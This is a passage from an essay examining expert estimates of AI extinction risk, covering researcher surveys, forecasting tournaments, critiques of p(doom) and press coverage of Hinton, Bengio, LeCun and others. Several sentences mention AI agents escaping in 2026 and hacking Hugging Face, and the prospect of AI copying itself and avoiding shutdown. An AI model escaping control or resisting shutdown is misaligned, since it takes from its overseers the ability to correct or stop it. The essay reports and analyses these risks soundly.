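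The median shows what a typical researcher thinks. The mean is more useful to someone who has to act on the risk and considers every respondent equally likely to be right, because it gives weight to the possibility that the worried minority is correct.

### Where the three laureates fall

The median answer to the first question was 5%, and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so the top of that range must be between 19% and 24%. People tend to give round numbers, so the range was probably 1% to 20%. If so, about a quarter of the researchers gave 20% or more, as Bengio did in 2023, and about a quarter gave 1% or less.

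Hinton's 10 to 20% is above the median but not unusual. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. LeCun is not alone either, since at least one respondent in twenty answered 0%.

The disagreement among the three therefore exists in the wider field too, but researchers are less divided into two camps than the three make it seem. About half of the researchers gave answers between 1% and 20%. Asked about long-run outcomes, 64% gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad ones. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% put the chance of an extremely bad one at 5% or higher.

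### Who answered, and who refused

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to having to assume that machines would outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. The version about losing control comes closest to specifying this, and respondents gave their highest estimates for it.

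Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, the movement that LeCun blames for fears of extinction. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to wipe people out. The funding is a reason to check the questions for bias, but it doesn't show that the answers were false.

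The low response rate could be a more serious problem. Suppose half of the 15% who replied put the risk at 5% or more, but only 30% of the other 85% would have done so. Then about a third of all the researchers would hold that view, and the true median would be below 5%.

AI Impacts took several steps to guard against this. Its invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few people can have quit in protest at the extinction questions. Respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of superhuman AI had the same 5% median as everyone else, so committed worriers are unlikely to have produced the result. These checks are convincing evidence that worried people eager to take part didn't skew the result, but they are weaker evidence about people like Dietterich, who stayed away because they disliked the questions. When AI Impacts later asked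 people why they hadn't taken part, only twelve answered, and two of them mentioned such objections.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, also ignored the invitation. She suspected that busy senior researchers would be less likely to answer, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations did respond at only 69% of the average rate. But citation counts made no significant difference to when respondents expected machines to outperform people. Mitchell also complained that AI Impacts had left out conferences on AI ethics. In the version that the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in October 2025, Grace and colleagues report that researchers from the four venues added in 2023 had similar opinions to those from the original two. This suggests that the choice among mainstream venues mattered little, but it doesn't show whether ethics researchers would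 have answered similarly.

The survey's age is now a bigger problem than its sample. Respondents expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI systems had solved problems of that kind by autumn 2026, three years after the survey.

Faster progress wouldn't necessarily have changed the surveyed researchers' estimates of the danger. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, but their median estimate of the risk from AI advances stayed at 5%. Their mean estimate for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. By contrast, a shorter timetable alarmed Hinton in 2023.

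### What newer surveys add

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. In October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon". Other researchers have published surveys since then, but they mostly asked different questions.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) received 4,260 usable replies for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, more than Grace's survey did. They invited nearly 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers in June and July 2024, so the opinions were more than a year and a half old when the results came out in March 2026. They chose not to ask for probabilities, which they think conceal researchers' uncertainty and the variety of their views. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control.

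The 3%, which LeCun's supporters could cite, is consistent with the 2023 survey, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Respondents to the 2023 survey had similar priorities. Of those asked, 86% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other scenario. The newer survey is good evidence that few researchers put extinction first, but it can't show how likely they think extinction is. It also had a lower response rate, with usable replies from about 4% of those invited.

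O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise two other surveys. In one, 76% of 475 AAAI members thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level general AI, which supports LeCun's view of language models. In the other, of 2,352 AI scientists, the largest group (41%) saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, while 21% were simply positive about it.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports more alarming probabilities from 272 AI experts, who answered the same questions over several rounds (the Delphi method) late in 2025. If the world carried on as usual, they gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With practical safeguards, only five risks remained above 10%. But a catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, so these figures don't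 update the 5% estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment.

Two self-selected groups, neither representative of the field, show how much survey results depend on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median of about 50% before the event, in answer to a slightly altered version of the 2023 question. In a 2025 forecasting survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes from human-level AI. Many of them seem to have been junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety.

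Kauk put the original question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. The models had probably learned from published estimates, including this survey, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Someone who asks a chatbot about the risk could easily conclude that experts agree on about 10%.

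### Does unfamiliarity explain the disagreement?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey by Severin Field, who emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The 111 who replied rated how much they agreed with nine statements about AI and how familiar they were with various technical ideas.

Their answers formed two clusters. Respondents in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. LeCun fits the first cluster fairly well and Bengio the second, although LeCun does want to build machines with objectives.

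Only 21% of respondents said they knew a fair amount or more about instrumental convergence, the technical name for Hinton's and Bengio's argument about instrumental goals. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Similarly, 15% of respondents familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

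Field suggests, on limited evidence, that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. About a tenth of the respondents were AI safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship that Field had also attended. They know such concepts from their work, which many presumably chose because they were already worried, so this group alone could account for much of the correlation.

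Field also gave respondents short passages to read, some of them arguing that AI was dangerous, but their opinions barely changed. This suggests that ignorance is not the main cause of scepticism, though one short passage is a weak test. Most respondents (77%) already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who had never studied the arguments.

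LeCun has debated AI risk with Bengio for years and still rejects Bengio's conclusion, so unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain his position. It might explain why a researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence puts the probability of catastrophe at 1%.

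## Can a probability for an unprecedented event be scientific?

In September 2026 the journalist Ezra Klein asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, about Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20%. Huang replied that the 10% was "not grounded on science" and that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Scribner, *Enough predictions*, Axios, 2026). Three weeks later Hinton responded in The Guardian that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would get on a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing.

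Hinton and Huang agree more than they seem to. Hinton had told CNN in August that estimates like his were wild guesses, so he had already conceded that his number did not come from research. Huang called concerns about AI safety legitimate, but the two disagree about whether anyone should act on a guess.

Hinton's bus comparison works only if the guess is roughly right. People board buses knowing that a crash is possible, because they think the chance is tiny. A passenger who heard "10%" would want to know whether it came from a mechanic who had inspected the brakes or from a stranger with a bad feeling. Hinton is between the two. He understands the machinery as well as anyone, but nobody has inspected a bus of this kind. A passenger might wait for the next bus even on a stranger's word, because the delay would be minor. Holding back AI could mean giving up a great deal, so the quality of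 the guess matters more.

Days before he rejected Hinton's probability, Huang gave one of his own, telling CBS there was "a 0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world, according to Hong (2026), in *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons*. Someone could believe both this and Hinton's figure for the coming decades, but Huang cited no research for his number either. He presumably meant "extremely unlikely", but taken literally, zero is a far bolder claim than 10%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the new evidence, so a probability of zero stays at zero whatever happens.

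Huang also has a lot to lose from a slowdown. Nvidia sells the chips that run much of the AI industry, and demand for them has made it the most valuable company in the world. Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) describes him as influential with the Trump administration and quotes him calling the end of humanity "complete nonsense". He told CBS that the people issuing warnings must have "ulterior reasons", but his own financial interest is easier to identify. That interest is a good reason to ask for evidence for his 0%, but it doesn't make Hinton's 10% better supported.

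### Three ways to justify a probability

Two years earlier, Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student at Princeton, and his professor Arvind Narayanan had made a much more careful version of Huang's objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argued that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a theory, or personal judgment. They think all three fail for extinction by AI.

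An inductive estimate needs a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question. Motor insurers have an excellent reference class, while political forecasters rely on looser ones. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but could also count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they consider extinction by AI far more unique than anything Tetlock had in mind. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but none of these shows whether people can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

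The choice of reference class can determine the estimate. Hinton's favourite class, less intelligent beings trying to control more intelligent ones, suggests a probability close to 100%. Someone else could choose technologies that people feared would end the world, which suggests a probability close to zero because none of them has, although nobody would have survived to record it if one had. Hinton told the BBC that the probability is hard to estimate because people have never faced a technology that might soon be smarter than they are, according to the Chinese site 凤凰网科技. If he is right, he needs a separate argument for calling 1% foolish, and LeCun needs one for ruling out 10%.

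A deductive estimate derives a probability from theory. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a good one is the estimate of asteroid risk, which combines theory with observation. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. They can extend that relationship to impacts too large and rare for anyone to have seen, then calculate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. No such relationship connects small AI accidents to the loss of human control. Some researchers have modelled when human-level AI might arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is shaky, and even a perfect forecast of the date would not establish whether people could control the AI.

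Only personal judgment remains, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". People often trust such judgments when the forecaster has a good record. Huang also relied on records when he said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. But a record is useful only if the skill carries over to the new question. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who predicts elections very well and then announces that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe the announcement, because predicting elections is nothing like predicting aliens. The same reasoning limits Huang's attack, because Hinton's mistake about radiologists is some evidence about his sense of timing but weak evidence about whether a superintelligent machine would obey people.

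### Can a record expose exaggerated fears?

Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that nobody could tell from a forecaster's record whether they exaggerate rare dangers. They compare two imaginary people who forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same except that they never go below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would have the better Brier score, a common measure of accuracy based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome.

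The calculation is correct, but it overstates the difficulty. Almost all of those trillion forecasts concern ordinary events, on which the two people perform identically, and the luck of who got which questions hides the difference between them. A better test would use only the forecasts of 1%. If those forecasts are right, the chance that none of 300 independent events happens is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So if none of the 300 events happened, most people would conclude that 1% was too high.

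This test fails for AI because nobody has 300 similar cases. A forecaster could collect 300 rare events, from dam failures to coups, but judging those well might show little about how well the forecaster judges the risk from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that Hinton's and Bengio's figures can't be checked this way, mainly because there is no reference class rather than because of the arithmetic of rare events.

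They suspect that most published figures are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then work among colleagues who think the same. They write that a high p(doom) has become a way of showing commitment in the AI safety community. These biases are plausible, but others could make estimates too low. People who build a technology for a living have reasons to think it safe, and anyone who has lived through several false alarms may dismiss a real one. Nobody can tell which biases are larger without outcomes to compare with the forecasts.

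### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest point is about politics. They object to a government using forecasts of extinction to restrict people, because it owes those people an explanation. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, or to companies using them. But if a government banned the release of open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, some companies and researchers would lose a great deal. A famous scientist's estimate that the risk is 10% would not justify that loss, because other reasonable people could reject the estimate and the scientist could not show how he got it.

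Governments don't always meet this demanding standard. They regulate nuclear reactors and new chemicals while experts still disagree about the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act. A government that always waited for a probability it could defend could not act in time against a danger that gave no warning.

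They repeated the argument in April 2025 in a longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which recommended policies that make society more resilient whatever the level of risk. Better protection for power grids, for example, would be worth having whether the chance of catastrophe were 0.1% or 20%. In November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani, they called AI transformative and took seriously the prospect that it would automate AI research, but did not assume that this would end in superintelligence. They called societal resilience the most neglected defence. Their distrust of p(doom) therefore does not come from a belief that AI is unimportant.

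### The 2022 tournament

The most thorough attempt to produce a better probability was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters, people whose past forecasts had been unusually accurate, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war and other dangers. They first forecast alone, then discussed their reasons in teams and revised their answers. The organisers paid them for persuasive arguments as well as good forecasts.

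Extinction forecasts can't be scored in time to reward anyone, so the tournament's organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other forecasters will say. Earlier research had found that this works about as well as ordinary scoring for some questions, such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. The method assumes that careful thought brings everyone closer to the truth, which makes the truth the best guess at other people's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this for AI, where forecasters have little evidence to think about. They also worry that participants in later tournaments could copy the published medians.

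The results for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 were:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% is near or above the top quarter of the AI experts' estimates and far above nearly all the superforecasters' estimates. Individual answers varied much more than the table suggests. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest.

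For extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' median was one in a million and the AI experts' was 0.02%. So Huang's "0%" for that date, if he meant "extremely unlikely", was close to what most of these forecasters thought in 2022. He and Hinton differ partly because their estimates are for different dates.

Months of paid discussion changed few minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found almost no quantitative models. The forecasters had speculated much as anyone might, for example that an AI might persuade its operators to hand over critical systems, or might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. Still, the superforecasters' low median does not fit easily with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that forecasters as a group exaggerate the risk. If that claim is right, an unbiased group would have given an even lower number.

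### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

One explanation for the stalemate was that people had not spent enough time on AI, which was only one of many topics in the tournament. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were sceptical about the danger and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other people in the effective altruism movement had recommended them.

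The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. They defined existential catastrophe strictly, as either extinction or a collapse in which the world economy or the human population stayed tiny for at least a million years.

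| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's estimate fell from 250 times the sceptics' to about 170 times. Even that drop overstates how much the debate persuaded people. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after GPT-4 came out.

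The study included only 22 people, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, so it can't show what experts in general believe. It is better evidence about why such disagreements last. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (the sceptics gave this a 90% probability and the concerned group 88%). But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

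When the researchers asked about the next thousand years, and included huge falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, the gap almost closed. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of these outcomes, and the concerned gave 40%. The sceptics therefore did not think AI harmless. Several said that a 1% risk of extinction would be very high, and one saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of mass death.

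The two groups began from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as the arrival of humans was to the large mammals of most continents. The concerned were also more willing to trust an argument with many theoretical steps. Eight weeks of discussion didn't settle which reference class to use or how far to trust such arguments. Hinton and LeCun have known each other for decades and still disagree in much the same way.

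### Evidence that would change the numbers

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, their term for questions whose answers would change the participants' minds before 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about a twentieth, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

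A crux does make a probability more accountable. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. This person thinks some reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their estimate will rise to 29.7%. These numbers have to fit together:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

A researcher can say in advance how much a specific observation should change their estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe. If they then stay at 25% whatever happens, others can accuse them of ignoring evidence. A researcher who states only "25%" isn't open to that criticism. Neither Hinton nor LeCun has published this kind of advance commitment.

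The sceptics distrusted theory and said that seeing dangerous abilities in the real world would shift their views. The escapes by AI agents in 2026 are that kind of evidence. However, the sceptics wanted to see AI acquire resources and avoid shutdown, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face didn't clearly do all of that, because breaking into a company is only part of it.

### Were the forecasters any good?

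In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts and found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across that question and three well-known benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%.

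Four questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, particularly as they all depended on the same surge in progress. But the error undermines the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate. A forecaster who expects powerful AI to come late will give extinction by 2100 a low probability, whatever they think would happen once it arrives. If AI is progressing faster than the superforecasters assumed, and they keep their other beliefs, their estimate should rise.

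The check shows that the superforecasters made a large mistake about AI despite their general skill, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. It doesn't show that the experts' 3%, let alone Hinton's 10 to 20%, is right. The experts were wrong in the same direction, though by less, and predicting when a machine will solve Olympiad problems is different from predicting whether it will obey people.

### Does refusing a number leave a hidden one?

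The most common reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people rely on probabilities even when they don't state them. A government that leaves AI alone is acting as if the risk were small enough to accept, and on this view it would do better to say how small it thinks the risk is.

Aryeh Englander, a reader, commented on the essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil. He accepted that the forecasts were unreliable and that good reference classes didn't exist. But he noted that the essay also said policies restricting AI were "likely to increase x-risk". He asked how anyone can be confident about which policies would raise the risk if uncertainty makes it impossible to say that the risk is 10%.

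Englander is right that "likely to increase" is a judgment about probabilities. It is easier to make than an estimate of p(doom), because one can know that removing a smoke alarm raises the risk from fire without knowing how large that risk is. But it still requires some evidence about how the policy works, and there is as little evidence about how restrictions on AI would work as there is about the danger itself.

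The reply also applies to Huang and LeCun, who dismiss the numbers and then speak as though the probability were near zero. It is a weaker objection to someone who follows a fixed rule about the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A minister can follow that rule without having any p(doom) in mind, just as a juror can acquit someone without deciding how probable their guilt is. Rejecting a policy therefore doesn't always imply a hidden estimate, since the minister may think the measure is unfair or doubt that it would work.

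The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), made the more basic objection that Narayanan and Kapoor misunderstand Bayesian epistemology, the theory that beliefs come in degrees, called credences, and should obey the rules of probability. On that theory, a credence can be legitimate without a reference class. That is true, but it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because the rules of probability permit a credence of 0.01% in an AI catastrophe as well as one of 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny that Hinton has a credence, but they argue that he hasn't given anyone else a reason to share it.

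### Do numbers expose disagreements that words hide?

In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all approved the same sentence.

The laureates' dispute is almost as good an example. In spring 2023, LeCun could underestimate how worried Hinton and Bengio were because they had so far given their warnings only in words. Once they gave percentages, that misunderstanding was no longer possible. In November 2026, Hinton went back to words and spoke of "a significant chance", which a listener could take to mean 1% or more than 50%.

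The event has to be defined separately from its probability. Scribner describes the estimate that Klein put to Huang as a 10 to 20% chance of "societal collapse", while Constantin describes the same estimate as the chance that AI wipes out humanity.

Numbers are also better than words for following a changing situation. In December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% in late January and to 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. Meanwhile, newspapers were publishing flat assertions that Russia would invade and that it would not. The forecasts were useful even though the war was too unusual to have an obvious reference class. But those forecasters could watch troop movements every week and had a result within months, whereas people estimating the risk from AI have less to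 watch and no result to learn from. Hinton's figures are a poor way to track the danger, because they have changed so little in three years while AI has changed so much.

### Are ranges more honest?

If a single number is too precise, a range might solve the problem. On CBS in April 2025, Hinton gave a range of 1 to 99% for experts in general and 10 to 20% for himself, according to Fortune.

The wide range better reflects what experts know, but it is almost useless for making decisions, since a government might do nothing about a 1% risk and almost anything to prevent a 99% one. It also excludes LeCun's estimate, and would exclude the median superforecaster's if the question were about extinction by 2100. The narrow range is more useful but suggests knowledge that Hinton says he doesn't have. "10 to 20%" sounds like a measurement with a margin of error, but he has no basis for saying that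 the true value probably lies within that range.

A better way to be honest is to show how the uncertainty is distributed. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that advanced AI is easy to control, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, and a 20% chance that it is hard to control, in which case the risk is 50%. Their overall probability is

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.08%.

This person can truthfully say "about 10%", even though they think the danger is most likely tiny. Another person might think the risk is 10% whether or not AI is easy to control. If researchers discovered that AI is easy to control, the first person's estimate would fall a hundredfold, while the second's would not change.

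Bates makes this point with a full model in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. He calculates a risk of about 1.6% from out-of-control AI, but warns that such averages mislead when the quantities behind them are uncertain by factors of hundreds or thousands. He would rather show the whole spread of possible risks. The logarithmic score, another common measure of accuracy, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the penalty leads such uncertain forecasters to report the high end of their range. But forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their average, so they may report a number well above the risk they consider most likely, as in the example, without exaggerating.

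### Four kinds of number

Much of the disagreement between Huang and Hinton comes from treating all probabilities alike. Sorting them into four kinds by where they come from helps clarify the dispute.

| Kind | Source | How others can check it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Counting or observing | Repeat the count | The average rate of car accidents |
| Model output | A calculation from stated assumptions | Test the assumptions | The chance of a giant asteroid impact; Bates' 1.6% |
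| Elicited expert judgement | Asking people a fixed question under set rules | Ask again, and compare their other forecasts with events | The tournament's 3% and 0.38% |
| Rhetorical signal | Choosing a figure to show how worried people should be | Hardly at all | Huang's "0%" |

The asteroid figure deserves much more trust than Bates' figure, although they are in the same row. A calculation can't be more reliable than its inputs, and observation supports the assumptions behind the asteroid figure, while Bates' figure rests on people's guesses about AI.

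Surveys are easy to misread for a similar reason. AI Impacts reports that the median researcher answered 5%. Anyone can repeat the survey to check that median, but it only measures what researchers said, and the true risk could still be 0.001% or 60%.

None of the laureates' numbers is a measurement. Hinton's private figure of more than 50% is an expert judgement, though nobody elicited it under set rules. His 10 to 20% began as the same kind of judgement, adjusted for other people's views. By October 2026, when he said he wasn't predicting anything, he was using it mainly to signal that the danger is serious. Huang's criticism is therefore accurate but does little to weaken his warning. Hinton can be right that the danger is serious even if his figure has no research behind it, but then he can't expect anyone to rely on the difference between 10% and 5%.

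LeCun's remark that an asteroid is more likely than AI to wipe out humanity is also a signal. It gains some authority from astronomy because the estimate of asteroid risk comes from a well-supported model, but LeCun has never shown how he reached his judgement of the AI risk. Bengio's "even 1%" is a threshold for action, not an estimate, so it doesn't belong in the table.

Bengio's 20% comes closest to something scientists could work with. If he used his published formula, the figure comes from a simple model whose inputs are his own judgements. One of those inputs can be tested, although the total can't. In July 2023 he gave an even chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade, and by the summer of 2033 it should be clear whether it has.

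## How did the numbers affect the press and the public?

Journalists covered the percentages widely, but they often played down the caveats and sometimes got the speaker or date wrong. There is much less evidence that the numbers changed what the public believes. Most Americans in one 2025 poll thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, a year before an Anthropic researcher made headlines by putting the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Experiments show that headlines about extinction make people take it more seriously, but not whether including a percentage strengthens the effect.

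### Hinton's caveat

When Hinton gave CBS his estimate of 10 to 20% in April 2025, he called it "just a wild guess". TechSpot opened its report with the percentage and printed the caveat much further down. The report ended with LeCun calling the threat "preposterously ridiculous", which reads like a reply to Hinton's estimate, but LeCun had said this two years earlier, before Hinton gave any percentage in public.

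TechSpot at least included the caveat, and it reported no time period because Hinton hadn't given one. When The Guardian covered his December 2024 BBC interview, the headline writer kept the 30-year period but replaced the 10 to 20% with a claim that he had shortened the odds. Hinton had, however, given METR the same range six months earlier.

### A resignation and a reply

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains his argument that researchers inside the companies can see the danger but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon thinks private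 companies should not make that decision alone.

The percentage came from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, who replied that Coxon was correct. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote of the chance that AI will kill all humans. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (making such a system pursue the goals its developers intend) and was "not clearly on track to".

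Coxon's post had 104 million views by the next day, though one person can account for several (Hopkins, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had covered the resignation within hours, so the post was already news when Hubinger replied, and the percentage can't explain the first wave of attention. It did give reporters a second story. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) lists CBS, the BBC, The Guardian and Axios among the outlets that covered it.

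The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept the number, the ten-year timeframe and Hubinger's job, but it combined "could kill" from his first sentence with the percentage from his second. Hubinger meant a 10% chance that AI *will* kill everyone, which is a much stronger claim than a 10% chance that it could. The line below the headline compared the figure to the New York Jets' odds of reaching the playoffs. The comparison helps readers understand the size of the number but not how reliable it is, since bookmakers, unlike Hubinger, can check their odds against thousands of games.

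A small news site's headline was less accurate still. Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, dropped "more than", attributed the estimate to the wrong man and changed the deadline, although the summary under the headline correctly credits Hubinger and gives the period as a decade. The date seems to come from Coxon, who wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Combining his date with Hubinger's percentage produces a forecast that neither of them made. If the risk were exactly 10% over ten years, at a constant rate, the chance by the end of 2030 would be only about 4%. One headline on an obscure site is little evidence of how common such mistakes are, but it shows how easily they happen when two people warn about the same thing in different terms.

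Reporters also overstated Hubinger's words, so leaving out percentages would not have prevented distortion. Stanciuc quoted "not clearly on track" accurately but then paraphrased it as Anthropic not being on a path to finding a plan, which is more definite and more pessimistic.

The day after the resignation, *Newsnight* asked Hinton about the figure, and he called 10% not unreasonable. He was reacting to a number the presenter had put to him, and his public estimates already take into account what others in the field think, so his answer was not fully independent. Viewers could easily have taken it as independent confirmation by a Nobel laureate. If Hubinger has also been influenced by colleagues who know Hinton's views, some of the two men's agreement comes from researchers listening to one another.

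### Lists of estimates

Axios responded to the September warnings with a list of well-known people's estimates. Roman Yampolskiy was at the top with 99.99%, followed by Elon Musk at around 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10 to 25% and Hinton at 10 to 20%. For LeCun, it gave his nuclear comparison instead of a percentage. The list did not include Bengio. Axios didn't explain why, but he has not offered a new number for three years, which makes him hard to include. Such lists will tend to underrepresent people who are worried but unwilling to guess.

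The list on If Anyone Builds It, by contrast, gives Hinton's private figure of more than 50% and Bengio's 20%, but mentions LeCun only as the man who shared their Turing Award. Everyone it quotes signed the Statement on AI Risk, so readers learn how worried some scientists are, but not that LeCun disagrees with them. Lists that give a number for all three usually put LeCun at 0% or under 0.01%, but neither figure seems to be his own.

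The *If Anyone Builds It* list also questions the practice of stating these probabilities. It says in a footnote that many people in Silicon Valley trade the figures "a bit like baseball cards", and that even 5% should cause extreme alarm. It also points out that two people can give the same high probability for different reasons. One may think that the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and the other that it can but won't. If the public assumes that everyone means the first, people may give up on preventing an avoidable disaster. Calling the number a guess doesn't correct that misunderstanding. The speaker would have to give separate probabilities for a world that acts and a world that doesn't.

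### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, an audience in Canada voted on the laureates' disagreement. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat", according to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023). Bengio argued for it with Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who considers such fears ungrounded speculation.

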